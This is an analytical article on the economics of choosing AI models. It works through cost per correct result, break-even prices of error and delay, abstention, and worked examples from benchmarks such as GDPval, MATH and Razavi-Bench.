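The buyer pays h for failures as well as successes, so the model that fails more often needs more checking. For the two models in the example:

| Cost of each check | Cheap model (60%, $0.10) | Stronger model (90%, $1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.17 | $1.11 |
| $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.67 |
| $1.70 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| $5 | $8.50 | $6.67 |
| $20 | $33.50 | $23.33 |

The two models cost the same per correct result when each check costs $1.70, which pays for 102 seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If a check takes longer than that, the model with ten times the fee is the better buy. As checks get more expensive, the fees matter less, and the low-fee model's cost per correct result approaches one and a half times the other's, which is the ratio of their success rates.

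With subscript 1 for the cheap model and 2 for the stronger one, the tie is at:

> h = (p₁ × c₂ − p₂ × c₁) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)

The threshold formula divides by the gap between the two models' success rates, so a small gap makes the threshold very high. If the cheap model succeeded 88% of the time instead of 60%, the stronger model would cost less per correct result only if checking cost more than $39.50 per attempt. The formula puts the threshold a little too low when reviewers can stop at the first serious fault, because rejecting a bad result then takes less time than approving a good one.

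A cheap model is most likely to be the better choice when a program can check the results, as with code that has thorough tests. When a person has to read every result, c/p (the cost per attempt divided by the probability of success) greatly understates the value of succeeding on the first attempt.

### Counting review and rework

Companies that sell expensive models have taken up this argument. Sarah Friar's July 2026 scorecard for OpenAI proposes a measure called "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". Its central calculation is a cost per correct result. A company adds up the full cost of a kind of work, including staff time, review, retries and rework, and divides it by the number of tasks that met the quality standard. Friar suggests starting with one workflow and sorting its results by whether they are ready to use, need correction or have to be finished by a person.

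Suppose a firm has a model summarise 1,000 contracts and pays its staff $60 an hour:

| Cost | Cheap model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $200 | $1,000 |
| Review, 5 minutes each | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Corrections, 10 minutes each | $1,500 (150 summaries) | $750 (75) |
| Summaries that staff finish, 40 minutes each | $2,000 (50) | $1,000 (25) |
| Total per usable summary | $8.70 | $7.75 |

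The stronger model's fees are five times as high, but the firm still saves 11%. If the stronger model avoided half as many errors, the two models would cost almost the same.

Zhang Yaqi's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI、Anthropic推出新指标*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic promoting cost per task while rivals with much lower token prices were winning over their customers. In the report, the technology analyst Gil Luria joked that the American labs want buyers to think of open-weight tokens as cheap toilet paper, which does the job but takes more sheets. According to Zhao Ying's *OpenAI再发文*, Friar added in September that better models reduce the number of attempts, while better hardware and software make each attempt cheaper. In the formula, these correspond to a higher p and a lower c.

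The scorecard itself doesn't apply the full method to OpenAI's models. In its main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.7% of a set of long programming tasks, against 69.9% for Claude Fable 5, at 36% lower estimated fees. That works out to about 39% less per solved task, nearly all of it due to the lower fees, but the comparison leaves out the cost of review and rework.

OpenAI's researchers had counted both a year earlier. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare the models' work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks in the published set, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the work, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's version, at a cost of $86. In the simplest arrangement, an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and does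 the whole task again if it isn't good enough:

> expected cost = model fee + review + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing the task by hand

The researchers counted a model's work as a success if the graders preferred it to the professional's. They reported the savings as ratios, which convert to approximately these amounts per task:

| Model | Success rate | Model fee | One attempt, then redo | Retry until it succeeds |
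|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |
| Expert alone | | | $361 | $361 |

GPT-4o cost seven cents per task, but using it made the work 11% more expensive. Reviewing a model's output cost $86, and having a person do the task cost $361, so a model has to succeed on at least 24% of tasks ($86 ÷ $361) to be worth trying. GPT-5 cost about 11 times as much as GPT-4o, but the total cost per task was $95 lower.

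GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert when only fees were counted. Such comparisons produced the headline that AI could do this kind of work about a hundred times faster and more cheaply, although Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) noted that the figures left out human effort. GPT-5 saved 15% when the cost included one attempt, a review and any rework.

The last column of the table is less reliable because it applies a model's average success rate to every task and every retry, a shortcut that Zellinger and Thomson object to. On a task that GPT-5 can't do, the expert would keep paying $86 for reviews indefinitely. Patwardhan and colleagues think their estimate is too pessimistic about the models, since a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing. Both points are reasonable, and most of the dispute doesn't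 affect the single-attempt column.

The standard for success was also strict. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Redoing only that share of the failures would have cut the cost with one attempt from $307 to about $150. But the analysis leaves out the damage from catastrophic results that the reviewer misses.

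Blockchain News' *GPT-5.4 GDPval Results* says OpenAI hasn't updated the savings analysis for its later models, and gives an estimate by Ethan Mollick, a business professor. GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professionals on 82% of tasks, and Mollick used another OpenAI model to estimate a saving of 4 hours 38 minutes on a seven-hour task. The one-attempt formula gives nearly the same answer. An hour of review plus an 18% chance of seven hours' work comes to 136 minutes, a saving of 4 hours 44 minutes before counting the model's own time. But Mollick's estimate counts ties as successes and allows one hour for review. With the 109 minutes of review that Patwardhan and colleagues measured, the saving would be just under four hours.

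Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* rates current models on a version of GDPval. Claude Opus 5.5 leads at 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. These chess-style ratings rank the models but don't show how often an expert would have to redo the work.

A buyer can still use the 2025 costs to judge whether a more expensive model is worth its higher fee. If redoing a task costs $361, each additional percentage point of success saves an average of $3.61 per task. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $25.60 more per task than GPT-6.2 Sol. If the difference were the same on work like this, Fable would have to succeed on about seven more tasks in every hundred than Sol to cover its extra cost.

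## Adding the cost of mistakes and delay

Cost per correct result leaves out the wrong results that nobody catches. If a model misreads an invoice and the company pays the wrong amount, the loss can be far larger than the model's fee. Waiting for an answer can cost money too. Adding both gives the total expected cost of a task:

> total expected cost = model cost + price of error × error rate + price of delay × waiting time

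The price of error is what one uncaught mistake costs the user, and the price of delay is what each minute of waiting costs. The error rate counts only mistakes that get past the buyer's checks. The model cost includes the cost of those checks and any retries.

### The break-even price of error

Ignoring delay for now, suppose a cheaper model costs c₁ per task and makes uncaught mistakes at a rate of e₁, while a stronger model costs c₂ and has a rate of e₂. If λ is the price of error, the two are equally good buys when:

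> c₁ + λ × e₁ = c₂ + λ × e₂

Solving for λ gives the break-even price of error:

> λ = (c₂ − c₁) ÷ (e₁ − e₂)

If one model costs $0.10 per task with 8% errors and a stronger one costs $1.00 with 5% errors, the stronger model costs $90 more over 100 tasks and avoids three mistakes. The two therefore break even when a mistake costs $30. If a mistake costs $10, the cheaper model has the lower total, at $0.90 per task against $1.50. If a mistake costs $100, the stronger model has the lower total, at $6.00 per task against $8.10.

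In this table, the stronger model always costs ten times as much as the cheaper one:

| Cost per task | 1 point fewer errors | 3 points fewer | 10 points fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 and $0.10 | $9 | $3 | $0.90 |
| $0.10 and $1.00 | $90 | $30 | $9 |
| $1.00 and $10.00 | $900 | $300 | $90 |

The break-even ranges from 90 cents to $900, even though the price ratio stays the same. It depends on how much more the buyer pays for the stronger model and how many mistakes that model prevents. If the cheaper model in the main example were free, the price ratio would be infinite, but the break-even would only rise from $30 to about $33. If the stronger model prevented one mistake in 100 instead of three, the break-even would triple.

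Percentage reductions in errors can mislead in the same way. Cutting the error rate from 8% to 5% removes 37.5% of the mistakes, and so does cutting it from 0.8% to 0.5%. At the same fees, the second improvement breaks even when a mistake costs $300.

### An experiment with hard mathematics questions

Zellinger and Thomson built their 2025 paper around this calculation. The buyer sets a price for each error, each unit of waiting time and each abstention, when the model declines to answer. Each price is the most the buyer would pay to avoid one of these. The best model has the lowest total cost.

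They tried this on six models and 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Three of the models reason at length before they answer and three don't. Zellinger (2026), in *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, lists the averages for four of them:

| Model | Reasoning model | Error rate | Cost per question | Seconds per question |
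|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 2.8% | 0.95 cents | 126 |
| o3 | Yes | 3.8% | 1.9 cents | 68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 5.8% | 7.9 cents | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 30.6% | 0.36 cents | 12 |

The other two, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, got 22% and 24% of the questions wrong.

Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models were the better buy once a mistake cost more than a small amount, but they give that amount as $0.01 in the abstract and $0.20 in the main text. Their chart is labeled $0.20 for questions of medium difficulty and $0.14 for the hardest. They have published only one version of the paper, and the thesis repeats the mismatch.

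The averages support a break-even of $0.14 for the hardest questions. The reasoning models cost an average of 3.6 cents per question and got 4.1% wrong, while the others cost about half a cent and got 25.5% wrong. Dividing the cost difference of about 3 cents by the 21.4-point gap in error rates gives roughly $0.14. The break-even would be $0.01 only if the reasoning models cost about 0.2 cents more per question than the others.

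The average includes some poor buys, but a buyer chooses only one model. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, the break-even cost of a mistake is 2 cents for Qwen3, 6 cents for o3 and 30 cents for R1. Qwen3 was cheaper and more accurate than o3 and R1, so buyers who didn't mind waiting had no reason to choose either of them. It would also have beaten a free model with GPT-4.1's accuracy if a mistake cost 5 cents or more.

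The questions came from MATH's training set, so some of the six models may have been trained on them. That could have widened or narrowed the gap, but the gap is so large that the break-even would probably have stayed under a dollar.

### Putting a price on delay

Qwen3 took almost two minutes longer per question than Llama 3.1 405B. If someone has to wait for the answer, the break-even price of error becomes:

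> (extra model cost + price of delay × extra minutes) ÷ reduction in error rate

A minute of waiting costs $1 if the person earns $60 an hour. At that price, the extra wait for Qwen3 costs $1.89, which is about 320 times the extra fee. These are the break-even prices of error for two of the reasoning models, each compared with Llama 3.1 405B:

| Price of delay per minute | o3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
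| $0 | $0.06 | $0.02 |
| $0.50 | $1.77 | $3.42 |
| $1 | $3.49 | $6.83 |
| $5 | $17 | $34 |
| $10 | $34 | $68 |

Delay also changes which reasoning model is best. Qwen3 has a lower error rate than o3 but is slower. If each minute of delay costs $1, the lower error rate makes up for the extra time only when a mistake costs more than about $96.

Zellinger and Thomson's own comparison covers all six models. Reasoning models generally did better when the price of error was above $10 and delay cost up to $5 a minute. When delay cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $100. These thresholds are approximate because they tested prices of error in tenfold steps.

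A person's hourly wage is the right measure of what delay costs only if they sit idle while they wait. Someone who can get on with other work loses much less, and waiting for an overnight batch costs nothing. The search box on a shopping site is at the other extreme. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a bad result there might cost $1, while every extra tenth of a second drives some customers away.

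A stronger model can also be faster. In a simulation by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of a set of computer tasks at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. Counting the cost of delay makes Astra a better buy in that comparison.

Higher effort settings, however, usually do take longer. Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra at $6.24 and 22.2 minutes per index task at max effort, and at $1.42 and 3.6 minutes at low effort. Another of the firm's listings has slightly shorter times. If someone has to wait for the result and their time is worth $1 a minute, max effort costs $4.82 more per task in fees and $18.60 more in time than low effort.

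### The case for always buying the strongest model

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that when AI does meaningful human work, buyers should typically use the most powerful model available, because mistakes cost much more than inference.

The buyer doesn't need an exact estimate of what a mistake costs, because nearly any real mistake costs more than $0.14, the threshold above which the reasoning models are the better buy. Suppose a person could do a task in five minutes, and the only consequence of a mistake is that the person has to do it by hand. At $60 an hour, a mistake costs $5, about 35 times the threshold. The non-reasoning models would be the better buy only if the person earned less than about $1.70 an hour.

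Choosing too weak a model can also lose far more money than choosing one that is stronger than necessary. Buying Qwen3 when mistakes turn out to be harmless wastes 0.6 cents per question compared with Llama 3.1 405B, while buying Llama when mistakes cost $5 loses $1.38 per question. Because the price of a given level of performance keeps falling while wages don't, the case for the stronger model on questions like these should improve over time.

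This argument is convincing for short questions on which one model is far more accurate. It doesn't justify simply buying the most expensive model, since R1 cost eight times as much as Qwen3 and made twice as many errors.

### Where the argument weakens

Much of the work companies now give AI costs far more than a few cents. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 in September. At max effort, the model cost $3.76 per index task and scored 66. One setting lower, it cost $2.72 and scored 65. If that extra point meant one fewer mistake per 100 tasks, paying the additional $1.04 per task would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than $104, but index points don't correspond to percentage points of errors.

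The differences are larger in the current version of the index, where Claude Fable 5.2 costs $25.60 more per task than GPT-6.2 Sol and scores eight points higher. Under the same assumption, the break-even threshold is $320, more than 2,000 times the one in the mathematics experiment.

But mistakes in longer tasks also cost more. If each mistake meant redoing a GDPval task by hand for $361, and eight index points really meant eight fewer failures per 100 tasks, Fable would still be slightly the better buy. High fees don't refute the argument, but they shrink its margin enough that the buyer has to do the calculation.

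Leading models also often differ little in accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), the top models in July scored 61, 60, 59 and 57, and the first-place model cost 26% less per task than the second. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. If two models make the same number of mistakes, a high cost per mistake is no reason to choose the more expensive one.

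The more expensive model can even be worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 cost $22.30 per task on a test of office projects, while the three highest settings of Opus 5 cost $10.41 to $17.79. All three had better ratings than Fable 5.

A much more expensive model can still be worth its price when the gap in quality is large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* compares Fable 5, at $3.48 per task in strategy and operations, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.03. Fable 5 cost over 100 times as much and led by 12 points. If that lead meant 12 percentage points fewer errors, Fable 5 would break even at about $29 per mistake, almost the same as in the main example, where the price ratio was ten.

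When a cheap process catches most mistakes, the most accurate model may be a poor choice. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) deals with a puzzle that takes more than a million steps, where one wrong move spoils the solution. The researchers had a model answer each step several times and chose the answer by vote. Of the OpenAI models they compared, GPT-4.1 nano had the cheapest tokens and o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest expected cost for the whole job. More expensive reasoning models would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini even if they never made a mistake.

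Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, object to using one default model. They describe an assistant asked in one morning to reword a meeting note, look up a supplier's current returns policy, and act on a customer's account. A clumsy sentence wastes a few seconds, while an unauthorised action on the account might cost thousands of dollars. A model may therefore be worth its price for the third request but not for the first. They also point out that some organisations can't send private data to an outside provider, which rules out many of the strongest models however much a mistake would cost.

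Zellinger and Thomson limited their advice to meaningful human tasks, so it may not apply to rewording a note. The advice is most reliable when the extra cost is a small fraction of the wages at stake and tests on the buyer's own work show a clear difference in errors.

### Estimating the price of error

A buyer can estimate the cost of a mistake by working out who would notice it, how long it would take to fix, and what damage it would do before it is fixed. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) counts the cost of a wrong answer as the staff time needed to redo the whole task by hand. This is easy to calculate but leaves out any harm done before someone notices the mistake.

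Abbas and colleagues count the damage from a mistake separately from the value of the work the user didn't get. The price of error should include each of these once. If a model wrongly approves a $40 refund and a clerk then spends ten minutes on the case at $30 an hour, the mistake costs $45.

#### Tagging support tickets

*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models on tasks such as labelling the reason for a customer's call. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.29 per 1,000 requests and averaged 75.6% accuracy, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $1.73 and averaged 77.4%. Gemini costs $1.44 more per 1,000 requests and makes 18 fewer mistakes, so it saves money if each mistake costs more than 8 cents, the price of about ten seconds of work at $30 an hour.

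If a wrong tag sends a ticket to the wrong team and someone spends a minute redirecting it, the mistake costs 50 cents and Gemini is the better buy. If the tags only feed a monthly chart of complaints, a mistake may cost less than a cent, and Luna is good enough. A model that cost 5 cents per ticket and made two fewer mistakes per 100 tickets than Gemini would pay off only if a wrong tag cost more than $2.40.

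The accuracy gap on individual tasks differed widely from the average. Gemini was 4.3 points better at recognising what a customer wanted, which would lower the break-even to about 3 cents if the cost difference were the same for every task. The two models tied at labelling the purpose of a call. Luna, the cheaper model, was 2.7 points better at judging whether a call met a quality standard.

#### Changing code under tests

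Automated tests catch many bad software changes before they do harm. Suppose one coding agent costs $0.50 per change and gets 30% of changes wrong, while another costs $5.00 and gets 20% wrong. The tests catch 90% of the bad changes, and each of those costs $2 to fix. A bad change that gets through takes a programmer four hours to find and repair at $100 an hour, so the price of error is $400.

| | Cheaper agent | Stronger agent |
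|---|---|---|
| Fee | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Fixing the changes that fail tests | $0.54 | $0.36 |
| Uncaught mistakes | 3% | 2% |
| Expected cost of uncaught mistakes | $12.00 | $8.00 |
| Total per change | $13.04 | $13.36 |

The cheaper agent is a slightly better buy, since the break-even is $432. Without the tests, the gap in uncaught mistakes would be ten points instead of one, and the break-even would be $45. Good tests can therefore save money on models as well as repairs.

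This assumes that the tests catch the same share of both agents' mistakes. In the earlier research on repeated attempts, weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed incomplete tests. If the tests caught only 85% of the cheaper agent's bad changes, its total cost would rise to about $19, well above the stronger agent's. A buyer should therefore measure how often each agent's mistakes pass the tests, for example by having programmers review a sample of changes that passed.

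#### Drafting a medical note

Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of error for a related job, medical diagnosis, from malpractice claims:

> price of error = average payout × chance that an error leads to a lawsuit

A doctor faces a lawsuit about once in 100,000 diagnoses, and two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, about one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. They take the average payout as $500,000, which makes the price of error about $333. They also describe the result as about $1,000, three times what their figures give.

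Even the $333 figure depends on a rough guess that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, based on a finding that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. If only one in 200 were wrong, the price of error would double. The figure also leaves out extra treatment and the harm to patients who never sue, so it better reflects the clinic's legal cost than the full cost of a wrong diagnosis.

A mistake in a note usually matters less. Suppose 99% of uncaught mistakes take a doctor ten minutes to correct later, at $120 an hour, and the other 1% lead to a wrong prescription or a missed follow-up, at an average cost of $20,000. The price of error is about $220 per uncaught mistake, and over 90% of it comes from the serious cases. If serious cases were a tenth as common, the price would be about $40.

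The clinic may not need to know which estimate is right. If the stronger model costs 10 cents per note instead of 2 cents and makes one fewer uncaught mistake per 100 notes, it is the better buy whenever an uncaught mistake costs more than $8. Both estimates, $40 and $220, are above that.

### Rare mistakes that cost a great deal

Two models with the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of how well models identify which patients at Nigerian clinics need a referral, penalizes each kind of mistake differently. The penalty is 20 units for treating an emergency patient locally. For referring a patient who could have stayed, it is 3 units if the referral is immediate and 1 if it is for the same day.

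Suppose two models each make ten mistakes per 100 patients. If all ten of the first model's mistakes are needless same-day referrals, they cost 10 units. If the second model makes eight needless referrals and misses two emergencies, its mistakes cost 48 units. The first model could make more than four times as many needless referrals and still be the better choice.

An average can still make a dangerous model look acceptable. *IyawoBench v2.0* counts a model as fit for use if its average cost is below 1.5 units per patient. Missing a needed same-day referral costs 5 units. If 5% of patients were emergencies and another 5% needed a same-day referral, a model that never referred anyone would average 1.25 units and pass.

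Abbas and colleagues avoid this by treating severe harms separately. The buyer sets a maximum probability for each one, rules out any system that exceeds it, and compares costs only among the rest, so low fees can't make up for too high a risk of missing an emergency.

It is still worth working out the price that a limit implies. If meeting the limit adds 50 cents to the cost of each task and reduces a harm from two in 10,000 tasks to one, the buyer pays $5,000 for each case avoided. That would be very cheap to prevent a death but expensive to prevent a lost parcel.

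Testing can rarely confirm that a model's rate of severe mistakes is below a set limit. To be fairly sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, a buyer would need to see the model complete about 3,000 tasks without a severe mistake. For rarer harms, restricting what the model can do is often more practical. Abbas and colleagues suggest letting an assistant write the explanation of a refund but requiring a separate check before any money moves.

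### Letting the model decline to answer

A model that passes doubtful cases to a person can make fewer mistakes, but the person's time costs money. With abstentions included, the total is:

> total expected cost = model cost + price of error × error rate + price of abstention × abstention rate + price of delay × waiting time

For a single question, passing it on is worthwhile if:

> chance that the model is wrong > price of abstention ÷ price of error

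If a person's answer costs $5 and a mistake costs $100, the model should refer a question to a person whenever it has more than a 5% chance of getting the answer wrong.

That chance is hard to know. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) used the length of a model's reasoning as a warning sign, because models tend to write more when a question is hard for them. On the same mathematics questions, passing the 7.5% with the longest reasoning to a person cut Qwen3's error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. Per 100 questions, that means roughly 1.9 fewer mistakes in exchange for 7.5 human answers, or about four answers for each mistake avoided. Passing on these questions therefore saves money if a mistake costs more than about four times as much as a human answer, which is $20 if each answer costs $5.

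The estimate assumes that the person answers instantly and is always right, so the real threshold would be somewhat higher. How well the method works also depends on the model. DeepSeek R1 became more accurate when it passed on questions that led to long reasoning, but o3 didn't.

Laskar and colleagues tested nine "decision models", which choose an answer from a fixed list and estimate the probability that it is right. One of them, JEV, correctly identified what a customer wanted 78.7% of the time overall, but 97.1% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of at least 90%. A company could accept those answers and have a person handle the others.

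However, when a customer's request matched nothing on the list, eight of the nine models detected this only 6% to 27% of the time, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 85% of the time. Twelve of JEV's 14 high-probability mistakes were failures of this kind, and a stricter probability cutoff may not remove them. The buyer's test should therefore include plenty of requests that match none of the options.

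### Choosing with a rough price of error

A buyer who knows only that a mistake costs between $10 and $100 can often still choose between two models. If the models break even at $3 per mistake, the stronger one is the better buy across the whole range, and if they break even at $300, the cheaper one is. Zellinger and Thomson therefore recommend comparing models over a range of prices per mistake, and report that the best choice often stays the same.

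The choice is harder in the main example because the break-even of $30 is inside the range. Choosing the stronger model wastes $0.60 per task if a mistake costs $10, while choosing the cheaper model wastes $2.10 per task if a mistake costs $100.

Total cost rises in a straight line with the price of an error, so a buyer who wants the lowest expected cost only needs to know the average of the possible prices. If every price from $10 to $100 is equally likely, the average is $55. If lower prices are more likely, so that a price between $10 and $20 is as probable as one between $50 and $100, the average is about $39. Both averages are above $30, which favours the stronger model.

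A better estimate of the price of error may not be worth much if there are few tasks. In the second case, knowing the exact price before choosing would save about 17 cents per task on average. For 1,000 tasks a month, that is $170, which might pay for a couple of hours of someone's time. For 100,000 tasks a month, it is $17,000, enough to justify tracing what a sample of past mistakes cost.

The error rates are uncertain too. If the buyer measured the three-point gap on 430 shared tasks, as in the earlier example, the true gap could plausibly be from 0.9 to 5.1 points. That could put the break-even anywhere from about $18 to $100, so the buyer may learn more from testing the models on more tasks than from refining the estimated price of an error.

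## What the last points of capability cost and what they are worth

The last few points on a test usually cost far more than the points before them, so the break-even price of error rises as a buyer moves up the range. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) measured how steep the rise is for one kind of engineering work. It tested 73 models on 50 analog circuit questions written by the circuit designer Behzad Razavi. Each model answered every question three times, at its highest effort setting and without tools. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, graded each answer from 0 to 4, and a model's score is the share of available points it earned.

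### What a better circuit answer costs

This table shows the best buys at three levels, with the cost of all 150 answers. One percentage point is worth one and a half answers, so the extra points convert into whole answers:

| Score | Cost of 150 answers | Extra cost | Extra credit, in whole answers | Cost per extra answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 88% | Under $3 | | | |
| About 95% | About $8 | $5 | 10.5 | About $0.50 |
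| About 98% | About $28 | $20 | 5.25 | About $4 |

At the 88% level, each answer's worth of credit costs about two cents. The last five answers' worth cost nearly $4 each, which is still cheap for engineering work. Four minutes of an engineer's time costs $4 at $60 an hour, so the top model is the better buy if a wrong answer wastes more time than that.

Recent versions of Claude Fable and Claude Opus cost more than twice as much as the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, and none of them beat it. Carbon cost more than Gemini 4 Argon because it wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer at the same price per token. The cost figures use list prices from 10 November, when Google Cloud was still selling Carbon at half its present price. If they include that discount and the 95% level still costs $8, the last step now costs about $9 per answer.

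The hardest questions tend to look easier than they are. One shows a circuit that resembles a cascode, a standard two-transistor arrangement, but one of its transistors is a different type. The 73 models averaged 23% on it. Answers that called it a cascode always scored zero, and the top models almost never made that mistake. A fluent textbook answer about the wrong circuit could easily get past a busy reviewer, so these errors may cost a buyer more than the average error. But a buyer can get reliable answers to nearly two thirds of the questions for about a cent each.

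### The same score five months later

Zhang and colleagues also list the cheapest model at each score, first in the month when a model reached it and then in November 2026:

| Score | Cheapest when first reached | Cheapest in November 2026 | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025, $2.41 | Qwen 3.7 Flash, $0.22 | 11 times |
| 70% | Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025, $2.41 | GPT-6 Luna, $0.93 | 2.6 times |
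| 80% | GPT-5.3, February 2026, $19.27 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, $2.73 | 7.1 times |
| 90% | Claude Fable 5, June 2026, $79.33 | Hy4, $4.77 | 17 times |

All of these costs use the November list prices, so the falls come entirely from newer models. The cost of a 90% score fell 17-fold in five months, far faster than the general trend, but the cost of a score usually falls fastest just after a model first reaches it.

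The last points of capability can become much cheaper within months. In June, going from 80% to 90% cost at least $60 more for the whole set, or roughly $4 per extra correct answer. By November, it cost about $2 more, or 14 cents per extra correct answer.

This price curve is also least certain at the top. With 50 questions, the last 3.5 points amount to less than two questions. The questions are also short and self-contained, and the leader is within two points of the maximum. A single model, Luna, did the grading. It scored between 70% and 80% when it answered the questions itself, though it had reference answers when grading. Its grades agreed closely with Razavi's, but partly because the researchers had used his verdicts to refine the reference answers.

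The full reference answers became public on 30 June 2026. Zhang and colleagues point out that nearly 90% of the rise in the top score came before then, so training on the answers can't explain most of it. But the remaining tenth, about seven points, took the top score from roughly 91% to 98%. Those points cost the most, and newer models could have gained some of them by training on the published answers. The same doubt applies to the 17-fold fall, because Hy4 came out in November, after the answers were published.

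### Ties on old coding tests

In coding, a higher price sometimes buys no extra points. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published costs per task for an extended version of FrontierCode 1.1, the predecessor of the coding test in the current Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5 scored 62.8 at $5.84, and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6 at $2.68. Devin Fusion, which combines strong and cheap models, scored 63.2 at $1.43. Cognition sells Devin, so it gains from this comparison. The update to Fable 5.1 cut the cost on the test by 54%, but Cognition expects it to save its users only 10% to 25% on real work.

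On short tasks, models with the same success rate can differ even more in cost. Ruby on Rails (2026), which maintains a toolkit for building websites, ran the cheap model GLM 5.3 Flash three times on each of 21 small coding tasks. The model succeeded in 52 of 63 attempts (83%), at five cents each. Grok 4.6 had the same success rate at 15 times the cost.

Harder tests break some of these ties. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents a model that the company built from the open-weight Kimi K3. It came within a few points of GPT-6 Astra on two coding tests, including FrontierCode 1.1, at a quarter of the cost. Six weeks later, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter grading. The results of the two announcements fit together like this:

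| Test | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 50.0% | 44.2% | 53.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 23.9% | 17.7% | 42.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 88.3% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 21.5% | 57.9% |

SWE-2 beat Astra on the older terminal test but got less than half Astra's score on the newer one. Cognition has an incentive to make SWE-2 look good, so SWE-2's low score on the company's own new test is quite believable.

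The break-even cost of a failure, above which the more expensive model is worth buying, depends greatly on the choice of test. Suppose SWE-2 costs $1 per task and Astra costs $4, and each extra point means one fewer failure per 100 tasks. On FrontierCode 1.1, Astra scores 3.3 points higher, so it is worth the extra $3 per task only if a failure costs more than $91. On FrontierCode 2.0, it scores 18.9 points higher, and the break-even falls to $16. The $91 figure is probably the better guide for a company whose programmers mostly ask for small, well-specified changes, and the $16 figure for one that hands over whole features.

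Cognition also charts FrontierCode 2.0 scores against the average cost per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest and is at the expensive end of the price-performance frontier, while Haiku, Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are at the cheap end. Cognition singles out Sol as particularly strong for its cost.

Achieving top scores on agent work can also take a long time. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index at max effort, but took an average of 44 minutes per task, as measured by Artificial Analysis. It wrote 275 million output tokens over the whole index, almost four times the median for comparable models.

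### Experiments on people's output

Scores and fees don't measure how much more work people get done with a stronger model. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, tested this in two randomised experiments, both reported under the title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. In the first (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and each had either one of 13 models or no AI. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7, and translators earned a bonus for good grades. The second (Merali, 2025) used a similar design, again with 13 models, for more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers.

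Both studies compare models by training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training them. It is a rough stand-in for a model's strength. These are the effects of having a model with ten times the compute:

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time taken | 12.3% less | About 6% less (could be chance) |
| Grade out of 7 | 0.25 higher | No measurable change |
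| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | $0.19 higher | $0.22 higher (could be chance) |

In the translation study, the average task took ten minutes without AI and just under seven with it. A further 12.3% saving on seven minutes is 51 seconds, which is worth 85 cents at $60 an hour. Even if a model wrote 5,000 tokens for each translation, the output would cost 20 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. Slower translators benefited much more. When Merali split the group by speed on a first task without AI, ten times the compute cut the time by 21.1% for the slower half and 4.9% for the faster half. A firm with very fast translators may therefore gain little from a stronger model.

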